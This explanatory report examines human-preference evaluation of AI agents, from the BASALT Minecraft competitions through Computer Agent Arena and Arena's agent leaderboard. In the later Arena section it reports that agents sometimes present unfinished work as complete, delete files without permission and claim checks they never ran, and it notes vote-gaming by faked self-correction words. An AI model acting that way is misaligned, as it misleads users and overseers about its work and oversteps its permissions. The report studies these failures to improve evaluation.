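Here x is an agent's rating on a task, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all submissions' ratings on that task. (TrueSkill's σ is a different quantity that measures uncertainty about a single agent's skill.) The overall score is the average over the four tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a task with widely spread ratings from determining the competition's outcome on its own.

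The organisers added the floor of 1 on the standard deviation, which was not in the proposal, because when agents perform similarly on a task, the standard deviation is tiny and dividing by it turns trivial differences into large ones. Judging by the published scores, the ratings for the 2021 house task had a standard deviation of about 0.09, far less than the typical uncertainty of 0.7 in a single rating. On TrueSkill's default scale, the best house-building agent would have beaten the worst about 52 percent of the time. Without the floor, these differences would have grown elevenfold, the team obsidian would have won the competition, and KAIROS, the actual winner, would have come fourth.

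However, the floor gives tasks with widely differing ratings much more influence than tasks where the ratings barely differ, which have almost none. This is partly what the normalisation was supposed to prevent. KAIROS came first mainly because of the waterfall task. The floor still seems the better choice, because without it, noise in the house task would have determined the winner. Any value for the floor is somewhat arbitrary, so organisers should set it before they see the results.

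### What a rating leaves out

A rating, like the comparisons behind it, does not measure whether an agent succeeded. Users of Computer Agent Arena also marked each attempt as correct, partially correct or wrong, and the two top-rated agents each got only about 52 percent of their tasks right, with the second-placed agent very slightly ahead. In 2022 the BASALT organisers included two human players and an agent that acts at random as reference points, so readers could tell that a rating of 0.73 was better than those of the other entries but far below those of the human players.

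Ratings from separate competitions are not comparable either. KAIROS won BASALT in 2021 with 0.67 and GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73, but each rating is relative to that year's average submission, and the 2022 field might have been much stronger. To put both years on one scale, judges would have to compare agents from 2021 directly with agents from 2022, or at least a few agents would have to compete in both years.

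Milani and colleagues built their dataset, which contains the videos and comparisons of 17 agents, partly so that researchers could match a new agent against these without repeating the old comparisons. This assumes that new judges apply the same standards as the old ones, which is not certain. The share of draws fell sharply between the two competitions, and Milani and colleagues say the move from hired contractors to Mechanical Turk workers may explain it.

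A single scale also fails when preferences are circular, as in rock–paper–scissors, and this can happen even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge of the house task cares most about tidiness and ranks three agents A, B, C. Another cares about the village's style and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares about location and ranks them C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry gives all three agents the same score, so the scores don't show that the judges disagree.

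Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by comparing the number of parameters with the number of pairs. With 12 agents, Bradley–Terry uses 11 free numbers to describe 66 win rates, one for each pair. They mention statistical tests that check whether the data fit a single scale. If the data do not fit, one option is the Borda count, which in its simplest form ranks agents by their average win rate against the others but does not predict individual matches. Another is a mixture model, which assumes several groups of judges, each with its own set of scores, though Fang and colleagues call such models notoriously difficult to analyse.

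With only a few agents, publishing a table of win rates for every pair is simpler than computing a ranking and loses nothing. When judges disagree about what matters, separate rankings for criteria such as style and location will be more useful than a single compromise ranking. The BASALT forms already collect the answers needed for these rankings.

### How fragile the rankings are

Most recent statistical work on preference leaderboards concerns language models. Their developers compete for places on public sites such as LMArena, where people vote between two models' replies. The same calculations apply to agents. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026), for example, starts from the Bradley–Terry formula.

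*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) finds that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking. This is a worst case, because the method looks for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing votes at random would have far less effect. Still, the order of two close leaders can depend on a few people's opinions. The study also cites work in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings.

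*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which uses over 100,000 human preferences from LMArena, shows that an attacker can raise a model's rank by voting only on other models. Although the Bradley–Terry formula calculates the chance of A beating B from their two scores alone, votes on other models affect the estimates of those scores. For example, a vote that lowers a rival's score also changes how the target's past results against that rival affect the target's own score. In the experiments, the attacker casts at most 10 percent of the votes and chooses each one greedily, picking whichever winner helps the target most.

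Honest votes can distort a ranking too, because volunteers choose what to ask and whether to vote. The French government's language-model arena, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that these effects influence its leaderboard and calls the positions "indicative rather than definitive".

Manipulation is less of a concern in agent competitions with paid and vetted judges, but these competitions have far fewer votes. Wang and colleagues tested their ranking of 12 agents by altering a random share of the votes. With 10 percent altered, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the original, meaning about four of the 66 pairs changed order. With 30 percent altered, the correlation was 0.61, or about thirteen pairs.

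Their intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from resampling single votes, and votes by the same person are not independent. The problem is greater in BASALT 2022, where 65 workers made 3,049 comparisons, an average of 47 each. A few workers with unusual taste could move an agent up or down the ranking. Resampling workers, with all their votes, instead of single votes would show how large this effect is.

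## The Minecraft competitions judged by people

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 used the whole procedure, from paired videos to TrueSkill ratings, to evaluate agents built by outside teams. The four tasks stayed the same, but the judges, the budget and the share of draws changed. Together, the competitions show how much the method costs and how far its rankings can be trusted.

### 2021: eight judges and mostly draws

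Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks in 2021. Shah and colleagues rated them alongside a baseline agent they had trained to copy recordings of human players. They hired contractors to make thousands of comparisons, and credited eight people with the work in their acknowledgements.

About 80 percent of the answers were draws. If the contractors made 3,000 comparisons, only 600 named a winner, or 150 per task. Eleven agents form 55 pairs, so each pair would have had fewer than three decisive votes per task on average. Many agents probably failed in similar ways. On the house task, all entries received roughly the same score, and a judge who sees two players wander without building anything has little basis for picking a winner.

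The final scores were 0.67 for KAIROS, 0.61 for obsidian, 0.55 for NotYourRL and 0.05 for the fourth team. TrueSkill's uncertainty for one agent on one task was typically about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the standard error is about 0.35 for a team's average and about 0.5 for the difference between two averages. The gap between first and third place, 0.12, is much smaller than that. Shah and colleagues accept that a second evaluation might reorder the top three, but they call the gap between those three and the other teams large. By this estimate, however, the gap between third and fourth place is only about one standard error, so a second evaluation might also have changed who came third.

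The figure of 0.7 may partly result from the trueskill library's default settings, which add a little uncertainty before every match to allow for changes in players' skills over time. With those settings and 80 percent draws, the uncertainty settles near 0.7 however many comparisons the judges make. The skills of finished agents don't change, so if the organisers kept the default, their ratings were somewhat noisier than necessary, and a single fit to all the votes would have been better.

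The three leading teams did well on different tasks, which Shah and colleagues took as a sign that the tasks test different abilities. The evidence is clear for the waterfall, where KAIROS scored 2.81 and the next team 0.21. It is weaker for the cave, where obsidian led the fourth-placed team by only 0.27. KAIROS won the competition despite scoring slightly below average on both the cave and the house.

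KAIROS also divided the work between people and machine learning. Its members wrote out the steps of each task by hand and trained an image classifier on about 82,000 frames that people had labelled, so that the agent could recognise places such as caves and open spaces. Only navigation was learned by imitating human players. The team later used human evaluators to compare this hybrid with purely learned and purely hand-written agents in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022).

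Because people judged the agents, any way of solving a task counted. This made the competition easier to run, since the rules could be loose and contestants asked hardly any questions about them. But the evaluation took longer than the two weeks Shah and colleagues had allowed in their proposal. They announced the winners only about a week before the December workshop, and they advised future organisers to allow three months.

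Anyone could also vote on a public leaderboard while the competition ran. The original plan required contestants to compare other teams' agents each time they submitted a new version, which would take an hour or two. The organisers also gave prizes by lottery to five voters. Even so, there were too few votes for a reliable ranking, and the contractors' final ranking was completely different.

This is the closest that BASALT came to a repeated evaluation, and the two results disagreed. Shah and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the small number of votes. But the voters were also different people, and some were ranking their own rivals, so noise may not explain all of it. Either way, the public leaderboard was a poor guide for contestants who had tuned their agents to it. The organisers recommended that future competitions make the leaderboard accurate or drop it.

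### 2022: a crowd with a quiz

For the second competition, the organisers replaced the contractors with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs on the site and an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent. They then took the Minecraft quiz, which had eight tick-box questions on topics such as which foods a player can eat, which creatures can hurt a player, and what a creature in a picture is called.

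The quiz's pass mark was 65 percent of the boxes, and random ticking would get about half of them right. Milani and colleagues meant the quiz to confirm basic knowledge of the game, and it can't confirm much more. It has no questions about village architecture or what makes a waterfall beautiful.

The organisers then read the reasons workers had written for their choices. They discarded 417 answers, about one in eight, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 answers from 65 workers. Milani and colleagues call this a healthy diversity, since the busiest worker gave only 10 percent of the answers. However, around ten workers gave more than 100 answers each, which together make up at least a third of the total.

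| Task | Comparisons kept | Draws | Decisive votes | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% | 521 | 5.0 min |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% | 472 | 4.9 min |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% | 510 | 5.3 min |
| House | 731 | 44% | 411 | 6.3 min |
| All | 3,049 | 37% | 1,914 | 5.4 min |

Draws were most common on the two building tasks, and the organisers collected extra answers there to steady the ratings.

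The times in the last column are surprisingly short. Two full-length attempts at the house task would fill 24 minutes of video, but judges took 6.3 minutes on average to watch them, answer eight further questions and write a reason. Either many attempts ended early or judges skipped ahead. Checking the written reasons would catch a worker who pasted the same sentence into every form, but probably not one who watched a third of each video. Future organisers could record how much of each video a judge plays.

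### What the votes cost

Milani and colleagues spent $14,849.16 on the 2022 judgments, slightly more than the $14,000 in prizes for the top three teams. The work took about 273 person-hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work for one person. Each comparison they kept cost about $4.87. Counting only the votes that named a winner, the cost was about $7.76 each, though draws also provide some information for the rating model.

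The 2021 proposal estimated that evaluation would cost about $100 per submission. The 2022 evaluation cost about $1,140 for each of its 13 teams. At 2022 prices, $100 per team would have paid for about 270 comparisons, or 67 per task. Ranking 17 agents takes at least 49 comparisons per task even if the judges never make a mistake, so the original budget would have left few comparisons for averaging out noise.

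Part of the overrun was avoidable. The organisers expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, aiming for $15 an hour. Workers finished in about a third of that time, so they earned about $44 an hour. If payment had been based on the measured time, the whole evaluation might have cost around $5,000, or nearly $400 per team. Lower pay might have attracted less careful judges, but nobody tested that.

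These prices make small differences expensive to confirm. By the formula in the previous section, confirming a lead of 50 Elo points takes about 385 decisive votes, which would cost about $3,000 at $7.76 a vote. Confirming a lead of 27 points would cost about $10,000. Both figures are for a single task.

### People far ahead, and scripts ahead of learning

Milani and colleagues give these normalised ratings for 2022, including the two human players and the random agent that serve as reference points:

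| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
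| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

No agent came near the human players on any task. The closest was GoUp on the waterfall task, which scored 0.73 below the weaker human. The two humans had co-written the dataset paper and knew the tasks better than almost anyone, so the table compares the agents with expert players. An ordinary player might have scored lower.

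GoUp led the second team by 0.60 and had the best score on every task except the cave, so first place was clear, unlike in 2021. Much of its agent was hand-written. The team trained image detectors to find animals, caves and flat ground, and a script then placed the pillars, walls and doors of the house with fixed sequences of actions.

The organisers had wanted to encourage teams to adapt a large pretrained model using human feedback instead. KAIROS, the 2021 winner, did this in 2022 but finished slightly below the organisers' own baseline.

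People who watch only the videos can't reward an interesting method, and the organisers did not ask them to. Instead, five advisers each gave $1,000 to a research approach they liked, and one of them chose KAIROS. Milani and colleagues say future organisers could adjust the balance between these research awards and the awards for performance. It seems sensible to let people who watch the videos decide which agent did the task better, and to judge the methods separately.

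### What the detailed questions added

The answers about which player was better overall would have been enough to produce the ranking, but Milani and colleagues also collected answers to the specific questions on each form. In total, they collected 27,905 answers, about nine per comparison.

On the waterfall form, judges first answered whether each player created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. They then compared the players on efficient movement, choice of location, quality of the picture and resemblance to a human. GoUp nearly matched the human players at creating a waterfall but fell well behind them on every other question, so the team could see from the answers which parts of its agent to fix.

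The animal pen form has six factual questions. Code could answer most of them, so paying people to do it makes sense mainly because the judges were already watching.

Milani and colleagues suggest using the random agent to check the judges. It should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, since an agent that achieves nothing usually does no damage. If judges praised its choice of location, the organisers would know something was wrong with the answers.

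The written reasons were less useful for ranking. Milani and colleagues ran them through a program that labels text as positive, neutral or negative. About 92 percent of the reasons were positive when a comparison involved a human player, and 63 percent when it involved the random agent. Tone did not differ significantly between the agents themselves, even between GoUp and the random agent. A judge explaining why one poor attempt beat another will often write something positive about the winner.

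### The dataset and its proxies

Milani and colleagues published the data as BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset. One part contains the 3,049 comparisons of 17 players, with the videos and the judges' reasons. The players were 13 teams' agents, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans. The other part contains 361 hours of people doing the four tasks, in 13,928 videos, with every key press and mouse movement recorded. Most of these videos came from 20 contractors paid $20 an hour.

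The release also includes the code for the voting website, so other researchers can add a new agent and collect votes on it. The benchmark rules allow an agent to see only the screen, forbid changes to the game, and require researchers to use the listed test worlds. The organisers warn that publishing everything may lead people to build agents that suit these four tasks and little else.

Voting is too slow and expensive for everyday development, so Milani and colleagues also use proxies from the human recordings. These include right clicks, movement-key presses and the length of an attempt, which stands in for difficulty. People took an average of 84 seconds to make and photograph a waterfall and 119 to fill a pen, and both averages fall between those for the cave and house tasks. An agent whose times are far from the human ones may be doing something wrong. A typical waterfall or pen attempt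 has 20 to 40 right clicks, far fewer than a house. Movement-key presses vary most on the cave task, and Milani and colleagues think that presses per step might be a better measure.

Like the two counts, the length of an attempt is better evidence of failure than of success, since an agent that spends six and a half minutes in a village may have spent that time stuck against a wall. Milani and colleagues' warning against optimising these easily exploited measures also applies to milder uses than training. A developer who makes 50 versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most human-like click count is still optimising click count, though more slowly than by training on it.

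The proxies describe only human players, so they don't show whether an agent with similar values also wins votes. A researcher could check this for one proxy, the length of the attempt, using the published videos and votes of the 17 players.

### How far the results reach

It is unclear why the share of draws fell from 80 to 37 percent between the two competitions, because too much changed at once. The judges were different people on a different platform, and they had to justify each answer in writing. Agents had also improved, partly because contestants could start from a pretrained model that could already get around in Minecraft. The 2022 matches also included expert humans and a random agent, whose matches are usually easy to decide. Showing some of the 2021 videos to Mechanical Turk workers would give a good indication of how much the judges mattered.

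The organisers also don't report repeating either final ranking with new judges. A researcher could partly test the 2022 ranking with the existing votes by dividing the 65 workers into two groups at random, computing a ranking from each group's votes, and seeing how often the rankings agree. GoUp would probably stay first in both. Eight of the eleven teams in the published table scored between −0.15 and −0.38, and their order could easily change.

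Both competitions used only Minecraft, which suits this method because millions of people know the game, so a short quiz can find judges who understand what they are watching. It is harder to find people on a job marketplace who can tell a good tax return from a bad one. The organisers collected no information about the judges' backgrounds, so nobody can check whether different groups prefer different houses.

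### Minecraft agents since 2022

Later work on these tasks has mostly replaced human comparisons with pass-or-fail criteria. The runner-up team of 2022 did so within a year, in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023). They tested only the cave task, and trained a classifier that distinguished cave frames from other frames with 97.9 percent accuracy. An attempt succeeded if the classifier detected a cave in 100 consecutive frames, or five seconds of play.

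Malato and colleagues also disabled the Escape key, so the agent no longer had to recognise that it had found a cave. The judges' answers in 2022 had suggested that GoUp's agent struggled with this. Malato and colleagues still had to look at unusual cases themselves, such as an agent that died before the five seconds were up or dug its own cave. Their agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for the best of the others.

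The most recent results are from an MIT group, in Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their agent, Mirror, uses a video model trained on footage of people doing the task to generate a short clip of what should happen next. A second model, trained by trial and error over five hours of play, predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce that clip. Ryu and colleagues ran Mirror in the 11 test worlds from 2022 and scored it alongside the recorded attempts of the 2022 entries.

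They used criteria that they call objective. On the cave task, the agent has to enter a cave or a ravine, which settles one of the unclear cases in the definition, whether a ravine counts as a cave. On the waterfall task, it has to place the water and end the attempt with the waterfall in view. Reaching the time limit counts as taking the picture. They don't give criteria for the pen or house tasks.

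| Task | GoUp, judges' rating | Humans, judges' ratings | GoUp, success | Humans, success | Mirror, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 0.31 | 1.94 and 2.52 | 36% | 95% | 82% |
| Waterfall | 1.21 | 1.94 and 2.42 | 36% | 100% | 36% |
| Animal pen | 0.28 | 2.52 and 2.46 | 18% | 95% | 0% |
| House | 1.11 | 2.28 and 2.34 | 91% | 100% | 0% |

The judges' ratings in the table are from 2022, and the success rates are from Ryu and colleagues. A version of Mirror that also learned from recorded human key presses did slightly better, succeeding 91 percent of the time on the cave and 45 percent on the waterfall. Each improvement is one extra success in 11 worlds.

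Mirror is clearly better at finding caves. It scored 82 percent, compared with 64 percent for UniTeam, the best of the 2022 agents on this task, and at most 45 percent for four newer Minecraft models that follow written instructions. Every agent that learned its behaviour scored zero on the pen and the house, where only GoUp's scripts succeeded. These zeros apply to specialised Minecraft agents, because the comparison included no general-purpose model of the kind that now operates computers.

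Pass-or-fail scoring misses some differences in quality, as the house row shows. GoUp built an acceptable house in ten of eleven worlds, almost as good as a person by this measure. But the 2022 judges placed its houses about midway between those of the human players and those of the second-placed team. A house that meets the criteria can still be in a bad place or in the wrong style, and the judges answered questions about both.

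Unlike GoUp's rating of 0.31, its pass rate of 36 percent shows how often it found a cave, and a team in 2030 could compare its own pass rate with that figure directly. The factual questions on the BASALT form already covered whether each player had found and entered a cave, so one set of judges could provide both the ranking and the success rates.

Other new Minecraft benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing tasks that code can check. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) sets 180 navigation tasks on maps modelled on real places and confirms each arrival from the agent's position. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has a coded success condition for each of its 80 tasks. For the shelter-building task, the code checks the shelter's structure and lighting. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can build a shelter, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would like to live there.

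Ryu and colleagues did not show Mirror's recordings to human judges, although the BASALT rules require human judges for the final evaluation. The waterfall task would be a good place to start a human comparison, because Mirror and GoUp each succeeded in four worlds out of eleven. GoUp's script often placed the water and then froze underwater, whereas Mirror could swim out. At the 2022 price, 100 comparisons would cost about $490 and would be enough to show each of the 11 pairs of videos to nine people.

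## Comparisons on live platforms and on real robots

The BASALT organisers chose the tasks and hired the judges. On a live platform, people bring their own tasks and judge the results themselves, so each voter knows what the task was supposed to mean. Some robotics laboratories now evaluate robots in a similar way.

### Two agents on identical computers

A user of Computer Agent Arena chooses Windows or Ubuntu and a starting state, such as an open website or one of their own files, and then types a task. The platform starts two identical virtual computers, and two anonymous agents attempt the task in parallel. Each agent receives a screenshot before every action. It can click, type, scroll, ask the user a question, or stop, and it has at most 50 steps. The user watches a replay of both attempts, made from frames recorded before and after each action. The user votes for one agent or a tie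 and marks how correct each attempt was before learning which agents they were.

One user asked the agent to encrypt a PDF with a given password, then reopen the file to check that the encryption had worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won, and the user marked its attempt as correct and the one by UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate computers, as partially correct. A programmer could have written a check for this task, but would have needed to write another for each new request.

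Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes from 1,058 people, of whom 237 were volunteers on the public site and 821 were paid participants from Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies. They kept 2,201 votes after filtering out repeated tasks, idle chat, tasks that needed an internet account or a payment, broken recordings, and votes on agents that had performed too badly to stay in the pool.

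Paid participants had far more votes discarded than volunteers did. Only 682 of their 1,645 votes were kept, so the other 1,519 votes used in the ranking must have come from volunteers, at about six votes each. If these counts are consistent, the volunteers were about a fifth of the users but cast more than two-thirds of the votes used in the ranking.

To check reliability, Wang and colleagues gave 100 recorded attempts to three new annotators and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for luck:

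α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.72 for preference and 0.78 for correctness, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that annotators agree no more often than chance. If left, right and tie were equally common, two people answering at random would disagree two-thirds of the time, so an alpha of 0.72 would mean that annotators agreed about 81 percent of the time. A common rule of thumb is to require an alpha of at least 0.8 and to accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Both figures are respectable for judgments that are partly a matter of taste, but they don't show whether the annotators, who were judging someone else's task, agree with the person who set it.

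### How far the ranking departs from the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" relative to existing benchmarks. The evidence is a chart that covers five of the 12 agents. OSWorld consists of desktop tasks that code checks by fixed rules, and the other two benchmarks set tasks on websites. This table shows each agent's position among the five, using the published leaderboard for the users' votes:

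| Agent | Users' votes | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

WebVoyager ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet, UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator in exactly the opposite order to the users, but OSWorld orders only one of the ten pairs of agents differently. The chart makes OSWorld look slightly further from the users' ranking because it places Operator above UI-TARS-1.5 in that ranking, whereas the leaderboard places UI-TARS-1.5 above Operator. The two are only 28 points apart, so the chart may come from an earlier count.

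CoAct-1, an agent that can write code and call software tools as well as click, is a better example of the gap between benchmark scores and users' judgments. Its reported success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, was 60.1 percent, the best at the time. On Computer Agent Arena it came fifth, and users marked 41.8 percent of its attempts as correct. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on technical jobs such as debugging code, but often ran code on everyday tasks where clicking would have worked better.

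CoAct-1's fifth place is based on only 110 votes. A rough calculation gives a 95 percent interval of at least 50 points either way, which covers third to eighth place. The drop in its success rate is larger than chance would explain, but the tasks also differed, and no agent on the platform got more than about 52 percent right.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tasks changes the ranking. They had a language model sort 1,000 user tasks by their similarity to OSWorld, checked the results by hand, and recalculated the ratings for each group. UI-TARS-1.5 rose on the tasks that resembled OSWorld. But there were only 207 such tasks, or about 60 votes for each of the seven agents in the chart. Each rating would have a standard error of nearly 40 points, on a chart that runs from 960 to 1080, so the shift could easily be noise.

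The description of the tasks is stronger evidence that the benchmarks miss something. Users' instructions averaged 17 words and often had no single right answer. Finding information made up 42 percent of the tasks, and creating content made up 31 percent. The agents' ratings differed most in these open-ended categories and less on more clear-cut work, such as renaming files, which is easiest to check with a program.

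### What wins votes

Agents with more correct attempts won more votes, and the relation is nearly linear. Wang and colleagues conclude that users mainly reward correctness. The relation may look stronger than it is, because each user voted and marked correctness on the same form, and might have been generous in marking an attempt they liked. When users marked both attempts as correct, the winning attempt was on average only about one step shorter and two seconds faster, too little to matter.

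Correctness does not fully explain which agent users prefer. Users marked 50 percent of UI-TARS-1.5's attempts as correct and 37 percent of Operator's, yet UI-TARS-1.5's 28-point rating lead implies that it would beat Operator only 54 percent of the time. One possible reason is that Operator asked useful questions when an instruction was vague. Across all agents, those that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many.

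Wang and colleagues also read 100 selected cases closely. They found that users sometimes preferred an agent that had failed, if it understood the request, made partial progress or tried to correct its mistakes. Because they selected the cases, this doesn't show how often it happens.

Preferring a good-looking failure makes sense if the other agent also failed, because the user still has to finish the job and a half-completed spreadsheet is more useful than an untouched one. A pass-or-fail check would give both agents zero. If the other agent succeeded, preferring the failure is usually a mistake, though it could be right if the successful agent also changed files it should have left alone. The released data include the vote and the correctness marks for each comparison, so a researcher could count how often a "wrong" attempt beat a "correct" one.

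Users also reward some traits that are easy to fake. Agents whose written reasoning contained words such as "retry" or "mistake" won more often. They were also correct more often, so the words may partly reflect real self-correction. But a developer who trained an agent to win votes could teach it to use these words without teaching it to correct itself, and users would have trouble noticing in the short time they spend on a replay.

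A replay can also leave out the important part of an attempt. CoAct-1's code runs in the background, so a failed command may leave no trace on the screen. Wang and colleagues say such hidden errors reduced its votes, presumably because users saw an agent that appeared to do nothing useful. Hidden errors could also help an agent, since a replay would still look clean if a script overwrote the wrong file. For agents that work through code, a fair replay would have to include the commands and their output, and the judge would have to be able to read them.

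Judges also reach different verdicts when they see less of an attempt. Wang and colleagues cut 100 pairs of attempts to the first 15 steps and asked three annotators to vote again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the original. If any BASALT judges skipped ahead, their verdicts may have been affected too. Wang and colleagues add that their own 50-step limit may disadvantage agents that are good at long plans.

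### The price of a vote

Each comparison on Computer Agent Arena cost about $1.24, compared with $4.87 in BASALT. Renting two virtual computers for about 15 minutes cost 2 cents, running the models cost 72 cents, and the paid judge received 50 cents. Volunteers were not paid. At the stated rate of £6 an hour, 50 cents would cover less than four minutes, so it seems to pay for judging the replay but not for waiting while the agents work. Since many sessions can run at once on rented machines, the number of votes depends mainly on how many people take part.

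Filtering removed about a third of the votes, but running the agents for those votes still cost money. If the discarded sessions cost as much to run as the others, each vote that counted cost about $1.65. About a third of the remaining votes were ties, so each decisive vote cost about $2.50. The 1,300 decisive votes needed to confirm a 27-point lead would cost a little over $3,000, compared with about $10,000 at BASALT's prices.

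On this platform, running the agents cost more than paying the judge, and agents have become more expensive to run since. In August 2026, Arena (2026), which ranks AI models on users' own work, reported a median cost of $3.31 per task for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting. At that price, running two agents for one comparison would cost more than $6, not counting the judge's pay.

### Agent Arena, a ranking without pairs

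Arena, formerly LMArena, became known for side-by-side votes on chatbots, but it launched its agent leaderboard on 4 June 2026 without them. In its Agent Mode, a user gives one agent a job, such as writing code or preparing a report, and works with it until the job is done or the user gives up. Arena randomly assigns the agent's main model, which decides what tools to use. It counted 160,480 tasks in one week. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, which are individual requests to run a command, write a file or search the web.

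At launch, Arena took five signals from these sessions:

- Confirmed success: whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint.
- Steerability: whether the agent's fix satisfied the user after a correction such as "no, do X instead".
- Bash recovery: how many further commands the agent needed to recover after it caused an error on the command line.
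- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to use a tool that does not exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with an average one. Suppose three models succeed in 70, 60 and 50 percent of their sessions. Their average is 60 percent, so the first model's effect is +10 percentage points. Models are assigned to users at random, so no model systematically gets easier jobs, and the difference should come from the model.

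The calculation has to correct for some models appearing more often than others. If Arena gave the first model to half of the users and each of the others to a quarter, the plain average over all sessions would be 62.5 percent, and the first model's effect would shrink to +7.5. The estimator therefore weights each session by one over the probability of drawing its model and divides by the sum of the weights. It also gives recent sessions more weight. Arena then averages the effects on the separate signals into one figure, which it calls net improvement.

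On 13 August 2026, the leaderboard covered 49 models and 1,793,983 sessions. Claude Opus 5 (High) led with +12.19 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5 (High) with +12.01 and Claude Opus 5 (Max) with +11.95. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 Max went straight to first place, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

These small leads are hard to confirm, even with so many sessions. Detecting a two-point difference in a single yes-or-no signal with a success rate of around 60 percent takes about 9,400 sessions per model, and the August data averaged about 36,600. But detecting the 0.24 points between first and third place would take about 650,000 sessions per model, or 130,000 even if averaging five independent signals cut the number by a factor of five, so the top three are effectively tied.

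### Repairs to the signals

Randomisation makes a comparison fair only if every session counts. The steerability metric originally covered only what happened after a user corrected the agent. A strong model probably needs correcting mostly on the hardest jobs, so its fixes were judged on harder work, and a model that got everything right the first time got no credit. The bash recovery metric had the same fault, because it counted only sessions in which something had gone wrong.

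Arena has since changed both signals. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 30 September 2026 steerability has covered every turn that can be judged, so an agent gets credit for needing no correction. On 12 October, Bash Recovery became Bash Reliability, which counts failures per command. At the same time, a language model replaced the fixed rules for determining whether a failed command was the agent's fault. Those rules sometimes counted an empty search result as an error and missed errors hidden by a longer chain of commands.

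On 18 November 2026 Arena announced further changes to the method and a new Agent Arena Index. Arena describes the index in its help pages as a ranking on four signals: Task Completion (the new name for Confirmed Success), Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. The index no longer includes tool hallucination.

Task Completion may still have a version of the original fault, because users decide whether to click, and a satisfied user may just download the file and leave. If this happens more often with strong models, the clicks will understate how good those models are. Arena could check this by comparing how often users of each model click at all.

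### What users lose and gain when they stop comparing

Dropping the second agent makes it practical to evaluate long, real jobs, since few people would supervise the same two-hour coding project twice to vote on it. Single sessions also avoid some distortions of side-by-side votes, such as users' tendency to favour the model on the left. Arena found this bias when it turned 10 percent of its ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026. It also found that users favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now includes a term for each effect in its Bradley–Terry fit.

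The main drawback of live platforms is that researchers have less control over the task. Agent Arena has no equivalent of the shared world in a BASALT match, so the difficulty of the job can determine how a session goes. Agent Arena has enough sessions to average this out, but a research group with a few hundred does not.

Users who see only one agent's work also have nothing to compare it with. If an agent presents unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing", a user who doesn't notice the gap may well approve it. A missing section on costs, for example, would be easier to spot next to a report that had one. In October Arena added a separate Alignment Index to look for this kind of failure. Its first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions, and Arena reported that even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

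Software also now does much of the judging that users used to do. Users give an explicit verdict only through the approve and disapprove buttons. Software has to interpret their praise and complaints, and a language model labels which commands failed. Software that misreads a sarcastic "great job" will repeat the mistake many thousands of times, and collecting more sessions won't correct it.

Arena has kept side-by-side votes where comparing is easy. Since 21 October, users who ask an agent for an image may receive two and vote for one, according to its *Product Changelog*. People can compare two pictures in seconds, but most volunteers wouldn't spend the time needed to compare the changes two agents each made to a large program over a week.

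### Robots in seven laboratories

Robotics researchers can't collect a million sessions, because somebody has to put the objects on the table each time. Unlike software developers, they also can't copy a test setting such as a kitchen exactly from one laboratory to another. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore does without a standard set of tasks and matches conditions only between the two attempts in each comparison.

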